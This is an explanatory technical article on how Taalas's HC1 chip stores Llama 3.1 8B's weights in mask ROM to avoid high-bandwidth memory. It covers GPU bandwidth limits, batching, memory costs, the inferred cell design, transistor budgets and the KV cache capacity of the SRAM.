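# How Taalas hardwires AI models into silicon without high-bandwidth memory

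## Why does a GPU wait on memory when it runs a language model?

Taalas, a Toronto company founded in 2023, makes chips that each run a single AI model, with the model's numbers fixed in the chip's wiring at the factory. Its first chip, the HC1, runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, without the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor in most AI hardware. The American chipmaker AMD (2026) announced in August that it would buy Taalas. *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026) reported that AMD completed the purchase on November 17.

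Most language models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), programmable chips with thousands of small arithmetic units. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) puts GPUs at roughly 80% of the revenue from AI accelerators. A GPU can run any model because the model's numbers are stored in memory and the chip fetches them as it needs them. When a GPU generates an answer for one person, fetching these numbers takes most of the time.

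### Weights, layers and tokens

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose the next token, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers that share one design but have different weights. Weights, or parameters, are numbers set during training that the model multiplies its inputs by. Llama 3.1 8B has about eight billion of them. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately and usually holds most of the layer's weights.

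The model's weights are stored in large tables. A token enters a layer as a list of numbers. The chip multiplies each number by the matching weight in one row of a table and adds up the products to get one entry of the output, then does the same for the next row. Each weight is therefore used in one multiplication and one addition per token. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one.

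A GPU runs a language model in two phases, prefill and decode. In prefill, the model reads the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the GPU can process them through a layer together and use each weight it fetches for all of them. In decode, the model writes its answer. Each token depends on the one before it, so the GPU has to finish one before starting the next. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes prefill as often limited by computation and decode as limited by memory. In Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba, decode reads roughly 100 times as many bytes per arithmetic operation as prefill does, according to *FengHuang* (2025).

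Decode also needs the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to process the whole conversation again at every step. According to *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026), each step loads the entire model and the active KV cache from memory to produce one token.

Llama 3.1 8B is a dense model, which means that every token passes through all the weights of every layer, so the GPU has to read nearly the entire model each time. The one large exception is the table that turns tokens into numbers, from which the chip needs a single row. The weights are far too big for the GPU's on-chip memory. By the time the last layer has run, later layers' weights have replaced those of the first layer, and the GPU has to read the first layer from memory again for the next token. Mixture-of-experts models route each token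 through a few of many alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, so a step reads only part of the model. All the experts still have to stay in memory, since any of them may be needed next.

### The ceiling for one user

If a GPU has to read all the weights once for each token, its memory sets a limit on how fast one answer can appear:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights

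Bandwidth is the number of bytes the memory can deliver in a second. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, Llama 3.1 8B takes about 16 gigabytes (GB). NVIDIA lists its H200 GPU with 141 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second (TB/s). Dividing 4,800 GB per second by 16 GB per token gives about 300 tokens per second.

Quantization raises this limit by storing each weight with fewer bits, though this loses some accuracy. With 8-bit weights, the model shrinks to 8 GB and the H200's limit doubles to 600. Patel and Singh report that one widely used method, GPTQ, reduces weights to three or four bits with little loss. The GPU doesn't need arithmetic units for the smaller format, because it can read the short weights and expand them before it multiplies. The H200 has no such units for 4-bit floating-point numbers, yet SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* lists 4-bit weights among the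 formats in which operators serve models on it.

A newer GPU raises the ceiling as well. For the DGX B200, a server with eight B200 GPUs, NVIDIA gives a combined bandwidth of 64 TB/s, or 8 TB/s per GPU. (Lenovo Press lists 7.7 TB/s for the B200, which would lower the results by about 4%.) The next generation, Rubin, reaches 22 TB/s in NVIDIA's preliminary specification. The formula then gives these limits for one user of Llama 3.1 8B on one GPU:

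| GPU | Bandwidth | 16-bit weights (16 GB) | 8-bit weights (8 GB) | 4-bit weights (4 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 4.8 TB/s | 300 tokens/s | 600 tokens/s | 1,200 tokens/s |
| B200 | 8 TB/s | 500 tokens/s | 1,000 tokens/s | 2,000 tokens/s |
| Rubin | 22 TB/s | 1,375 tokens/s | 2,750 tokens/s | 5,500 tokens/s |

Real systems stay below these numbers. The H200 generates around 230 tokens per second on this model, according to Nvidia's baseline data cited in heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*. If that run used 16-bit weights, the GPU reached about three quarters of its limit. Reading the KV cache also uses bandwidth. The amount is small in a short conversation, but at 128,000 tokens the cache is about as large as the 16-bit weights and would halve the limit.

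An operator can get past this limit by splitting the model across several GPUs. Each GPU reads only its own part of the model, so eight H200s have eight times the bandwidth of one. But the GPUs must exchange results within every layer, and Ma and Patterson point out that these messages are small and frequent, so the delay of each message matters more than the capacity of the links. Another way is speculative decoding, in which a smaller model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. When the drafts are good, the large model produces more than one token each time its weights are read.

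Neither method is likely to bring a GPU up to the speed Taalas advertises. In the company's launch post, *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic gives the HC1's speed as about 17,000 tokens per second per user. To match that, a chip that fetched Llama's weights from memory for every token would need about 51 TB/s of bandwidth even at three bits per weight, more than twice what a Rubin GPU has.

### Batching

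The arithmetic takes almost no time. Generating one token with Llama 3.1 8B requires a multiplication and an addition for each weight, or about 16 billion operations. NVIDIA lists the H200 at 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers, but that figure assumes that half of the weights are zeros in a regular pattern. For ordinary dense weights, the rate is half that, about 990 trillion. At that rate, the operations for one token take 16 microseconds. Reading the weights takes 3.3 milliseconds, roughly 200 times as long, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

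Operators compensate by batching many users' requests, so the GPU fetches each weight once and uses it for everyone in the batch. With 100 users, the H200 still needs 3.3 milliseconds to read the weights, but each read produces 100 tokens, which raises total output from 300 tokens per second to 30,000. Each user still gets at most 300 tokens per second, because each of their tokens requires a new pass through the weights.

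The gain stops when the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. That happens at a batch size of

users = operations per second × bytes per weight ÷ (2 × bandwidth)

which comes to about 206 for the H200. Quantizing to 8 bits leaves the number unchanged, because the chip does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast and reads each weight in half the time. Past that point more users only slow each other down. With 400 users and 16-bit weights, one step takes about 6.5 milliseconds of arithmetic, so total output levels off near 62,000 tokens per second and each user's share falls to about 155.

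Engineers usually generalize this with the roofline model, which Patel and Singh use throughout their review. The model compares the number of operations a workload does for each byte it reads with the chip's peak arithmetic rate divided by its bandwidth. Memory is the bottleneck when the workload's ratio is lower than the chip's, and computation is the bottleneck when it is higher. An H200 working on 16-bit numbers can do about 206 operations for each byte it reads, while decode for a single user requires one.

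Prefill is limited by computing speed rather than memory bandwidth. With a 1,000-token prompt, the GPU uses each weight 1,000 times per reading, and by the same figures the H200 could process the prompt in about 16 milliseconds. Writing an answer of the same length would take at least 3.3 seconds.

In practice, the boundary between compute-limited prefill and memory-limited decode is less clean. *SPAD* (2025), a design for separate prefill and decode chips, models both phases on hardware like Nvidia's H100 and finds that prefill becomes sensitive to memory bandwidth when the prompt is very short (64 tokens, for example) or very long. Decode moves towards a compute limit in large batches, as the calculation above suggests. But batching only lets users share the reading of the weights. Each user has a separate KV cache, and the GPU must read all of the caches at each step, so Patel and Singh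 conclude that the attention part of decode stays limited by memory at any batch size. In long conversations, reading the caches can cancel the gain from batching while the arithmetic units are still far from fully used.

Operators therefore have to trade speed against cost, since larger batches make each token cheaper but each answer slower. The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* describes the same trade-off on GPUs and reports that the HC1 can answer quickly without batching.

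New GPUs have made the imbalance worse. With 8-bit arithmetic, the same formula gives 206 users for the H200, about 280 for the B200 and about 400 for Rubin, so each generation needs more simultaneous users to keep its arithmetic units busy. The trend is old. Ma and Patterson calculate that the 64-bit arithmetic rate of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

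### DRAM, SRAM and HBM

Keeping the weights on the processor itself would reduce the wait, but storing them there takes too much room. SRAM, one of the two main kinds of rewritable working memory, holds each bit in a small circuit of about six transistors. It is fast because chipmakers can build it from the same transistors as the arithmetic units and place it right next to them, but it takes up a lot of space. At 16 bits per weight, Llama 3.1 8B comes to 128 billion bits, and storing them in SRAM would take about 770 billion transistors. The HC1, a chip close to the largest size that current equipment can print, has 53 billion transistors in total.

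Cerebras and Groq, two American AI chip makers, nevertheless filled very large chips with SRAM. Ma and Patterson think this was plausible when the companies started a decade ago, but language models soon became too large to fit in the SRAM, and both companies later had to add external DRAM.

DRAM stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor, with a single transistor to reach it. This makes it much denser than SRAM and cheaper per bit. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to refresh it many times a second. DRAM factories tune their process for deep, narrow capacitors and transistors that leak very little, while logic factories tune theirs for transistors that switch fast and many layers of wiring above them. These goals conflict, so manufacturers normally put DRAM on separate chips.

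Bajic presents this divide as the root of the complexity in AI hardware, and Ma and Patterson agree in substance. He overstates it in two places. He writes that compute chips cannot be built with DRAM processes, but the memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix have both put small processors inside memory chips. Ma and Patterson object that the logic in these chips runs slower and uses more power. Bajic also writes that accessing off-chip DRAM is thousands of times slower than accessing on-chip memory. This can't be true of delay, because Ma and Patterson put a read from high-bandwidth memory at 10 to 100 nanoseconds, and a thousandth of that is shorter than one cycle of a processor's clock. It could be true only of the total bandwidth of many small on-chip memories working in parallel.

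High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is a stack of DRAM chips connected by vertical wires through the silicon and mounted beside the processor in the same package. The short distance allows a very wide connection. A stack of the newest generation, HBM4, has 2,048 data pins and delivers about 1.6 TB/s at a common speed grade. A standard DDR5 module, which plugs into a server's main board, delivers 0.05 TB/s, so it would take 32 of them to match one stack.

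### What HBM costs

HBM uses little power per byte delivered. Ma and Patterson put an HBM4 stack at roughly 40 watts and a DDR5 module at roughly 12 watts, and at those figures the stack provides about ten times the bandwidth per watt. But a GPU needs several stacks. The eight stacks in a Rubin GPU would draw about 320 watts, which is considerable given that Lenovo Press lists an entire B200 at 1,000 watts.

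Memory is now the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from 52% of spending on components for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon's AI chips at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. The logic chips, which do the computing, made up 13%, and the advanced packaging that joins them to the memory made up 15%. The estimates are based on filings and analysts' reports, and memory's share could be anywhere from 54% to 73% if every cost were at its most unfavourable extreme.

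By Ma and Patterson's figures, HBM cost 1.35 times as much in 2025 as in 2023, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth, because taller stacks are harder to make. Ordinary DDR4 memory became much cheaper between 2022 and 2025. In 2026 demand exceeded supply, and the price of every kind of memory jumped. That July, *HBM prices set to double in 2027* (Han, 2026) cited industry sources who thought the price of HBM could more than double in 2027.

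Supply is also tight. A separate Epoch AI estimate found that the same four chip designers used over 90% of the world's HBM and of its main type of advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic production. An AI chip that needed neither HBM nor that packaging would still need advanced logic production, the only one of the three that was comparatively plentiful. Memory makers have shifted capacity towards HBM at the expense of other DRAM. *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, forecasts little relief from SK Hynix's new factories before late 2027.

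SK Hynix itself warned in October 2026 that the general memory shortage could last even longer, through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). It has already committed more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028 under long-term agreements. These agreements are firmer evidence than the forecast, because SK Hynix gains from scarcity. But its shares stood about 50% below their mid-year peak, partly because investors feared a slowdown in AI spending, which would ease the shortage sooner.

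### The energy of moving a number

Fetching a weight also takes far more energy than multiplying by it. Patel and Singh give 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for reading 64 bits from off-chip DRAM, against a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation on the chip. Those figures are for 45-nanometre-class technology, which is well over a decade old. The DRAM range is too high for current HBM, which at 40 watts for 1.6 TB/s uses about 3 picojoules per bit, or about 200 for 64 bits.

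Arithmetic now takes less energy too, so the gap remains. *Any-Rate* (2026), which proposes a way to store weights in very few bits, models the energy use of a specialised chip that generates text for one user. It assumes that reading each bit from DRAM takes 3.7 picojoules, so fetching a 4-bit weight takes about 15. Multiplying by that weight takes only 0.01 to 0.02 picojoules at the arithmetic efficiency the paper assumes. Computation accounts for at most 0.2% of the modelled energy per token. The share would be higher on a GPU, whose arithmetic uses more energy than the specialised chip's.

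This energy gap, like the gap in time, is widest for a single user. When 200 users share each read of the weights, the energy needed to read a 16-bit weight falls from about 59 picojoules per token to 0.3. The waste is greatest when an operator keeps batches small to deliver very fast answers.

Moving data still takes energy when the memory is on the chip. *TokenJoule* (2026) reports that on modern GPUs, a DRAM access takes roughly three times as much energy as an access to the large shared cache on the chip, and eight times as much as an access to the small memory inside each core. Putting all the weights in the nearest SRAM would therefore cut the energy needed to fetch them to about an eighth. To save much more than that, a designer has to shorten the remaining distance between each stored weight and the circuit that multiplies by it.

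## How does the chip store a weight and multiply by it in the same place?

Taalas removes most of the distance between the weights and the arithmetic by storing the weights in read-only memory and building the arithmetic into and around it. The company has said what this memory does but has kept the circuit secret. Its patent applications point to a method in which shared circuits compute every product that an input could need, and each memory cell only selects the right one.

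### The mask ROM cell

A memory is a grid of wires, with word lines running one way and bit lines the other. In mask ROM, a single transistor at each crossing acts as a switch. A voltage on one terminal, the gate, lets current flow between the other two, the source and the drain. Reed (2017) describes a ROM from the chip company Tekmos that uses about the simplest arrangement. The gate connects to the word line and the source to ground. The drain connects to the bit line only where the designers have placed a contact, a small plug of metal whose presence or absence stores one bit.

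*ROM*, a set of teaching slides from the Milwaukee School of Engineering, explains how a circuit reads such a cell. All the word lines start at a low voltage, while a weak connection to the power supply holds the bit lines high. The circuit then raises one word line, which switches on every transistor in that row. If a cell has a contact, its transistor pulls the bit line to ground, and the line reads as 0. Otherwise, the line stays high and reads as 1.

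The factory prints the contacts with a photomask, a stencil for one layer of the chip's pattern, and nobody can change them afterwards, so engineers have mostly used mask ROM for start-up code and fixed settings. But a mask ROM cell is very small, with one transistor per bit where SRAM needs about six, and unlike DRAM it has no capacitor to refresh. Logic factories can make it from their ordinary transistors, so it can go among the arithmetic units.

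A cell can also hold more than one bit if its wiring offers more than two options. *Improved Mask ROM Device*, a patent document that is not from Taalas, describes a cell with one transistor whose source the designer can leave unconnected or join to one of three lines. That gives four possible readings, or two bits. In general,

bits per cell = log₂(number of possible connections)

so a cell with one transistor and 16 possible connections would store four bits.

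### What Taalas has disclosed

Taalas calls the HC1's weight storage a mask ROM recall fabric. Paresh Kharya, the company's vice president of products, told The Next Platform that Taalas pairs it with an SRAM recall fabric for data that changes, such as the KV cache. Ljubisa Bajic, the co-founder and chief executive, added that the ROM fabric can use a single transistor to store four bits and do the multiplication related to them.

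He called the scheme "fully digital" and described the idea behind it as a clever trick that the company did not want to broadcast. He said his engineers designed the circuits from scratch and did much of the layout by hand.

The chip's design is described as digital, so it does not use the analog method found in many published designs for computing inside a memory. In the analog method, each cell passes a current that depends on its weight and its input, and the currents add up on a shared wire. This takes very few transistors, but electrical noise and small differences between cells make the sums inexact. A digital circuit works only with zeros and ones and gets the same answer every time.

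One of Taalas's own patents muddies this a little. A forum thread, *chat jimmy a nearly instantaneous ai chatbot*, quotes a passage about storing a large model in "dense but noisy memory" and then fine-tuning it to offset the noise. That would make more sense for an analog memory than for the one Bajic described. But companies often patent more than they build, and Bajic was speaking about the product itself, so his account is the better guide to the HC1. (The person who posted the passage concluded that Taalas was attaching DRAM to a modified Nvidia GPU. This can't be right for the HC1, an 815-square-millimetre chip of Taalas's own design.)

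### Multiplying by selection

A 4-bit weight can have only 16 different values. A language model multiplies each input number by thousands of weights, but this can produce only 16 different products. A chip can therefore calculate those 16 products once and use each weight to select the right one.

Taalas's patent application *Large Parameter Set Computation Accelerator Using Memory with Parameter Encoding*, published in 2025, covers such a design. According to its abstract, multiplier circuits produce a set of outputs, memory cells store addresses that correspond to parameter values, and a selection circuit uses an address to pick one of the outputs.

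A small example shows the saving. Suppose that weights have only two bits and that the four permitted values are −3, −1, 1 and 3. An input of 5 feeds six weights, one for each of six outputs. The multipliers compute −15, −5, 5 and 15, and each weight selects one of these. The next input is 2, for which the multipliers compute −6, −2, 2 and 6. An adder for each output then sums what its weights have selected:

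| Output | Weight for input 5 | Selected product | Weight for input 2 | Selected product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 15 | 1 | 2 | 17 |
| B | −1 | −5 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 5 | −1 | −2 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 15 | −3 | −6 | 9 |
| E | −3 | −15 | 3 | 6 | −9 |
| F | −1 | −5 | 1 | 2 | −3 |

An ordinary circuit would do 12 multiplications here, six for each input, while the shared multipliers do eight. With 4-bit weights, the method would do more multiplications than an ordinary circuit on an example this small, because it would compute 16 products for each input to serve only six weights. It breaks even at 16 weights per input and saves multiplications above that.

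Llama 3.1 8B is far past that point. Each input to one of its weight tables is multiplied by 8,192 weights on average, so 16 shared products replace 8,192 multiplications, a 512-fold reduction. This cuts the multiplications for one layer from 218 million to about 426,000. The real saving must be smaller, because signals can't cross a large chip quickly and the designers probably had to repeat the multipliers in many places. The chip also still has to do the additions, since every weight contributes a number to some total.

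In such a design, each extra bit in a weight doubles the number of products. Three bits need eight products and four bits need 16, which a designer can plausibly run past every cell as separate wires, but eight bits would need 256.

### One transistor

The abstract alone doesn't establish that each weight needs only one transistor. Its description would also fit a conventional ROM with a selector beside it, where the chip reads four bits and the selector uses them to choose among 16 lines. Such a selector takes dozens of transistors.

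Outside readers of the patents have suggested that the cell is the selector. The factory connects each cell's transistor to one of the 16 product lines through a via, a short vertical link between layers of wiring. When the transistor switches on, it passes that line's signal to the output. The position of the via then stores the weight and determines which product comes out. This would explain why Bajic credited one transistor with both storing and multiplying.

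Another Taalas patent application from 2025, *Mask Programmable ROM Using Shared Connections*, makes this more plausible. It describes a dense ROM that stores several bits per cell, with the contents set by vias. Neighbouring transistors share their drain and gate connections, which saves room because a connection can take up as much space as the transistor it serves. XPU.pub's *Taalas Technology to Boost AMD AI Performance and Efficiency* likewise describes cells that hold two or four bits or that have several bit lines each, though it cites no sources for its account of the circuit.

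The steps do not all have the same support:

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| The chip keeps its weights in mask ROM | Taalas's statements |
| Multipliers compute an input's product with each permitted value | Abstract of the accelerator application |
| Each cell stores the address of one product, and a circuit selects it | Abstract of the accelerator application |
| Vias set the contents of cells that hold several bits | ROM application |
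| The cell's own transistor does the selecting | Outsiders' inference, consistent with Bajic's claim |
| Cells take turns on an output line, with a shared adder at its end | Inference from how such a cell would have to work |

The last row follows because signals would collide if two cells put different ones on the same output line at once. So the chip would have to process the inputs one at a time, switching on one cell per line while an adder at the end of the line keeps a running total.

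A single transistor also passes only one signal at a time, but a product has many bits (12, for example, for an eight-bit input and a four-bit weight). The simplest solution would be to send the bits of each product down the line one after another, though Taalas may have found a better one.

Another possible explanation is that the chip doesn't use product lines. It would read the bits of each weight from an ordinary ROM and multiply in steps, adding a shifted copy of the input for every bit that is 1, which takes at most four additions for a 4-bit weight. This well-known method would work, but it fits Bajic's description less well because each weight would need four one-bit cells and the multiplication would happen in a separate circuit.

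Taalas did not invent the underlying techniques. Gigantor Technologies' US patent *Custom mass multiplication circuits* (2023) describes a neural-network circuit that multiplies each incoming value by many weights at the same time. *Lookup-table Multiplier Using ROM/Tie-off Cells* (2025) proposes a read-only table, with only a couple of transistors per cell, that several multipliers share. *FSDB* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes computing inside ROM as an established way to fit a whole neural network on a chip, often with a little SRAM alongside for flexibility. Bajic told The Next Platform that the invention was "not particularly difficult" and that others had missed it because nobody had pursued this approach. If the inferred design is correct, Taalas added a way to pack the selection circuits so tightly that billions of weights fit on one chip.

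### One token through 32 layers

At the advertised 17,000 tokens per second, the HC1 has 59 microseconds for each token, assuming it makes one pass through the model per token. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so each gets about 1.8 microseconds. When heise online tried the company's chatbot, it saw nearly 16,000 tokens per second, which would still leave less than 2 microseconds per layer.

A token enters a layer as a list of 4,096 numbers, which the attention block multiplies by three tables with 25 million weights in total. One result is a query, which the chip compares with the stored keys of earlier tokens to determine how much of each token's information to bring in. The chip then multiplies the outcome by a fourth table, which has 17 million weights. Next, the feed-forward network uses 117 million weights to expand the list into two lists of 14,336 numbers each. It combines the two and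 uses another 59 million weights to shrink the result back to 4,096 numbers.

That makes 218 million weights in four rounds of multiplication. Each round needs the results of the one before, so the rounds can't overlap much. Even if attention took no time, each round would have to finish in less than half a microsecond. After layer 32, the chip must also score all 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary, which involves another 525 million weights and must fit within the same 59 microseconds.

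The HC1 runs the whole model in less time than an H200 takes to read the weights of one layer. At 16 bits per weight, those weights come to 436 megabytes, which take 91 microseconds to read at 4.8 TB/s.

The 51 TB/s of bandwidth that a conventional chip would need to match the HC1 applies to 3-bit weights. With more bits per weight, the requirement rises:

| Bits per weight | Read per token | Bandwidth at 17,000 tokens/s | Equivalent in H200s | Equivalent in Rubin GPUs |
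|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 GB | 272 TB/s | 57 | 12 |
| 8 | 8 GB | 136 TB/s | 28 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 GB | 68 TB/s | 14 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 GB | 51 TB/s | 11 | 2.3 |

These are minimums because they leave out the KV cache and the delays of splitting a model across many GPUs. HBM also needs roughly 3 picojoules per bit, so delivering 51 TB/s would take about 1,200 watts, excluding arithmetic. Bajic told The Next Platform that an entire HC1 card uses about 200 watts.

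The HC1 avoids this traffic because the weights stay in place and the token's numbers move to them. If these numbers have 16 bits each, a layer passes 8 kilobytes to the next. The layer's weights, at three bits each, take up 82 megabytes, about 10,000 times as much. More than 8 kilobytes moves within a layer, and charging the wires inside the ROM also takes energy. But the data travels only a short distance on one chip, and there is far less of it than if the weights had to move.

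### Counting the transistors

The HC1 has 53 billion transistors for Llama's eight billion weights, or about 6.6 per weight. That count covers everything on the chip, including the SRAM, the adders and the control circuits. If Bajic's claim holds for every weight, the weights take up eight billion transistors, or 15% of the total, leaving 45 billion for everything else.

This is compatible with his claim but doesn't prove it, because an ordinary mask ROM with one bit per transistor would also fit. It would need 24 billion transistors for 3-bit weights or 32 billion for 4-bit weights. The count does rule out storing the weights in SRAM, which would need 144 billion transistors even at three bits per weight. It also rules out giving each weight its own multiplier, since even a small one takes several hundred transistors.

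Each weight can't have its own adder either. Adding a single pair of bits with a standard circuit takes about 28 transistors, more than four times the number available for each weight. An adder wide enough for these sums, with a register to hold the total, might need around a thousand. So the HC1 must share its adders among many weights, regardless of how the cell is designed.

The timing allows for this. Taalas has not published a clock speed, but one billion cycles per second would be normal for this type of chip. At that speed, an adder could do about 1,800 additions in the 1.8 microseconds each layer has, so about 120,000 adders could handle the layer's 218 million weights. If each of the 32 layers had its own set, the adders would take nearly four billion transistors, or 7% of the chip. Sending the products one bit at a time would make the adders slower but much smaller, and the total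 number of transistors would be about the same.

Shared multipliers would need even less room. A layer would need only about 230 of them to compute 426,000 products in the same 1.8 microseconds, compared with 120,000 if every weight required its own multiplication. These are lower limits, because no real circuit keeps all its parts busy all the time, but they show that a design of this kind could reach the advertised speed with the number of transistors the HC1 has.

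Bajic's claim that the chip stores data at "DRAM-level density" is harder to support. Eight billion three-bit weights on 815 square millimetres come to about 29 million bits per square millimetre, and recent DRAM chips hold roughly ten times as many. The comparison is a little unfair to the HC1, because most of its transistors do something other than store weights, while a DRAM chip needs a separate processor. But the ROM alone would match DRAM only if it fit into about a tenth of the chip's area, and Taalas has not published how much it occupies. The density would be somewhat higher if many of the weights had more than three bits.

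### Three bits or four

In his launch post, Bajic describes the HC1's basic number format as a custom 3-bit type and says that its Llama combines 3-bit and 6-bit parameters, which somewhat reduces the quality of its answers. The second-generation chip, the HC2, is the first to use standard 4-bit formats. Yet when the HC1 launched, Bajic claimed that a single transistor stores four bits.

He may have been describing the cell's general capability or thinking of the HC2. The HC1's cells may also have 16 possible connections, with its number format using only eight of them. Taalas has not said which explanation is correct. For the HC1, it is safer to assume eight products per input, which would double the saving in multiplications to a factor of 1,024.

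A 6-bit weight has 64 possible values, too many for separate product lines. The chip could instead build each one from two 3-bit cells. Any 6-bit number can be written as 8a + b, where a and b have three bits each, so that

input × weight = 8 × (input × a) + (input × b)

Both products in brackets are among the eight that the multipliers have already computed, and multiplying by eight in binary only means shifting the digits three places. A 6-bit weight would then take two transistors, which fits easily within the overall transistor count. This is a guess at how Taalas did it, but this method would let the company use more precise weights where the model needs them without designing another kind of cell.

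The 4-bit floating-point numbers planned for the HC2 suit the method even better. In the most common format, a weight can be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign. Doubling and halving are shifts, which need nothing but wiring. Herbst, Pellauer and Reda (2025), in *HaShiFlex*, use the same fact in a different hardwired network, where all the weights are powers of two and rewiring replaces multiplication entirely. With the 4-bit format, the products for 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 are shifted copies of the input, and those for 1.5, 3 and 6 are shifted copies of three times the input. The circuit can get three times the input by adding the input to its own double. One addition per input, plus some changes of sign, therefore produces all 16 products. (The standard formats also give each small block of weights a common scale factor, which the chip would have to apply separately.)

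### Codebooks

The weight values don't have to follow a standard format or be evenly spaced. A chip can use a codebook, which is a short table of permitted values, and store only the position of each weight's value in the table. XPU.pub gives the example of 1,000 weights of 16 bits each. Each weight becomes an eight-bit position in a table of 256 values, so the ROM stores 8,000 bits instead of 16,000, plus about 4,100 for the table. In a model with billions of weights, the table's share of the storage is negligible.

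Selection among shared products works naturally with a codebook. If a cell's wiring picks line 5, its weight is entry 5 of the codebook, which is the number the multiplier behind that line uses, so the cell doesn't need to store the value. A 256-entry table would require too many lines, so XPU.pub's example illustrates codebooks in general better than it does the HC1. With 3-bit positions, the table would have eight entries, and engineers could space them more closely near zero, where most of a model's weights lie.

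The HC1 may not work this way. The forum thread lists a Taalas patent application titled *Hardware implemented codebook pointers*. A custom 3-bit type could well be a codebook with eight entries, but Taalas has not published the values. According to XPU.pub, standard 4-bit formats may be making codebooks obsolete.

A codebook has an advantage over a fixed format because its entries can be any numbers. This means the chip needs real multipliers instead of a few shifts, but they add little overhead because so many weights share each product. If the table is in rewritable memory, as XPU.pub reports, an operator can also load new values after the chip has left the factory, even though every cell's wiring stays the same.

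## What can still be changed after the chip is made?

The HC1's weights are permanently wired in, but the chip still needs memory it can write to while it runs. The KV cache depends on what each user types, so it can't be fixed during manufacturing. *Ankhdjet* (Pai, 2026), which presents an open-source tool for turning a model's weights into a chip layout, describes the cache as the only part of a hardwired chip that must stay rewritable no matter how much chip area is available.

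Taalas keeps the cache in SRAM, along with any LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights that adjust the model. Operators can also set the size of the context window, the maximum amount of text (prompt and answer together) that the model can work with at once. Bajic mentions only adapters and the context window when he describes the chip's flexibility. XPU.pub also lists reloadable codebooks and layer maps, but the evidence for these is much weaker.

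### The SRAM recall fabric

Kharya told The Next Platform that the ROM and SRAM fabrics together store the model and do all the KV cache computations. Taalas has not described the SRAM circuit, but Llama's design determines what it has to do. For every new token, each layer adds lists of numbers called keys and values to the cache. The layer then compares the token's query with the stored keys, turns the resulting scores into shares that add up to one, and uses those shares to compute a weighted average of the values.

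At the HC1's advertised speed, reading a cache of 2,000 tokens of 16-bit keys and values for each new token takes 4.5 TB/s of bandwidth. This is nearly all the bandwidth of an H200's HBM and about 90 times what a DDR5 module delivers. Taalas can therefore reach this speed without HBM only by keeping the cache on the chip.

In *ROMA*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe such an arrangement in more detail. Their chip, which they simulated but did not build, has 256 units for multiplying by weights, each with ROM for the base model and SRAM for adapters and the cache. In *BitROM*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) instead put DRAM cells on the chip for the cache, which reduces traffic to external memory but doesn't eliminate it.

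### How much text fits

In each layer, Llama 3.1 8B has eight key-value heads, which are separate sets of keys and values. Each key or value is a list of 128 numbers. One token therefore adds

32 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 = 65,536 numbers

to the cache, where the 2 counts the key and the value. At 16 bits per number, this takes 128 KB. The total grows in proportion to the length of the conversation:

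| Tokens in the cache | 16-bit numbers | 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 262 MB | 131 MB |
| 6,144 | 805 MB | 403 MB |
| 8,000 | 1.05 GB | 524 MB |
| 128,000 | 16.8 GB | 8.4 GB |

Taalas has not published how much SRAM the HC1 has, but the chip's transistor count sets an upper limit. If all 53 billion transistors were used for six-transistor SRAM cells, the chip would hold 8.8 billion bits, or 1.1 GB, which is enough for about 8,400 tokens at 16 bits. That would leave no transistors for the weights or arithmetic, so the real capacity must be well below 1.1 GB. For comparison, *Exstill* (2026), a proposal for a different single-chip processor, lists 500 MB of SRAM for each of Nvidia's Groq 3 chips, which rely on SRAM to hold their models.

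Llama 3.1 8B can handle contexts of 128,000 tokens on a GPU. The cache for a context that long would be 15 times what an HC1 can hold at 16 bits, and more than seven times at 8 bits. A single HC1 therefore can't support the model's full context with the whole cache on the chip, whatever the setting.

The best public clue to the actual limit comes from a Hacker News discussion of Bajic's announcement, *The path to ubiquitous AI (17k tokens/sec)*, which began on launch day in February 2026. One commenter copied a counter from the company's chatbot that read "447 / 6144 tokens". This suggests a window of 6,144 tokens, or roughly 4,600 English words, which is about 5% of what the model supports. The chip's limit may be higher, since the counter shows only how Taalas had set up the demonstration. Bajic writes that the window is configurable but gives no maximum.

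If the HC1 keeps all 6,144 tokens in SRAM, it probably stores them at 8 bits or fewer. At 16 bits, the cache alone would take 39 billion transistors, nearly three quarters of the chip. At 8 bits it would take 19 billion, which is easier to fit beside the weights. The simulated ROMA chip has 304 MB of SRAM on 504 square millimetres in a similar manufacturing process. The same proportion would give the HC1 about 490 MB, which would hold the 8-bit cache but not the 16-bit one.

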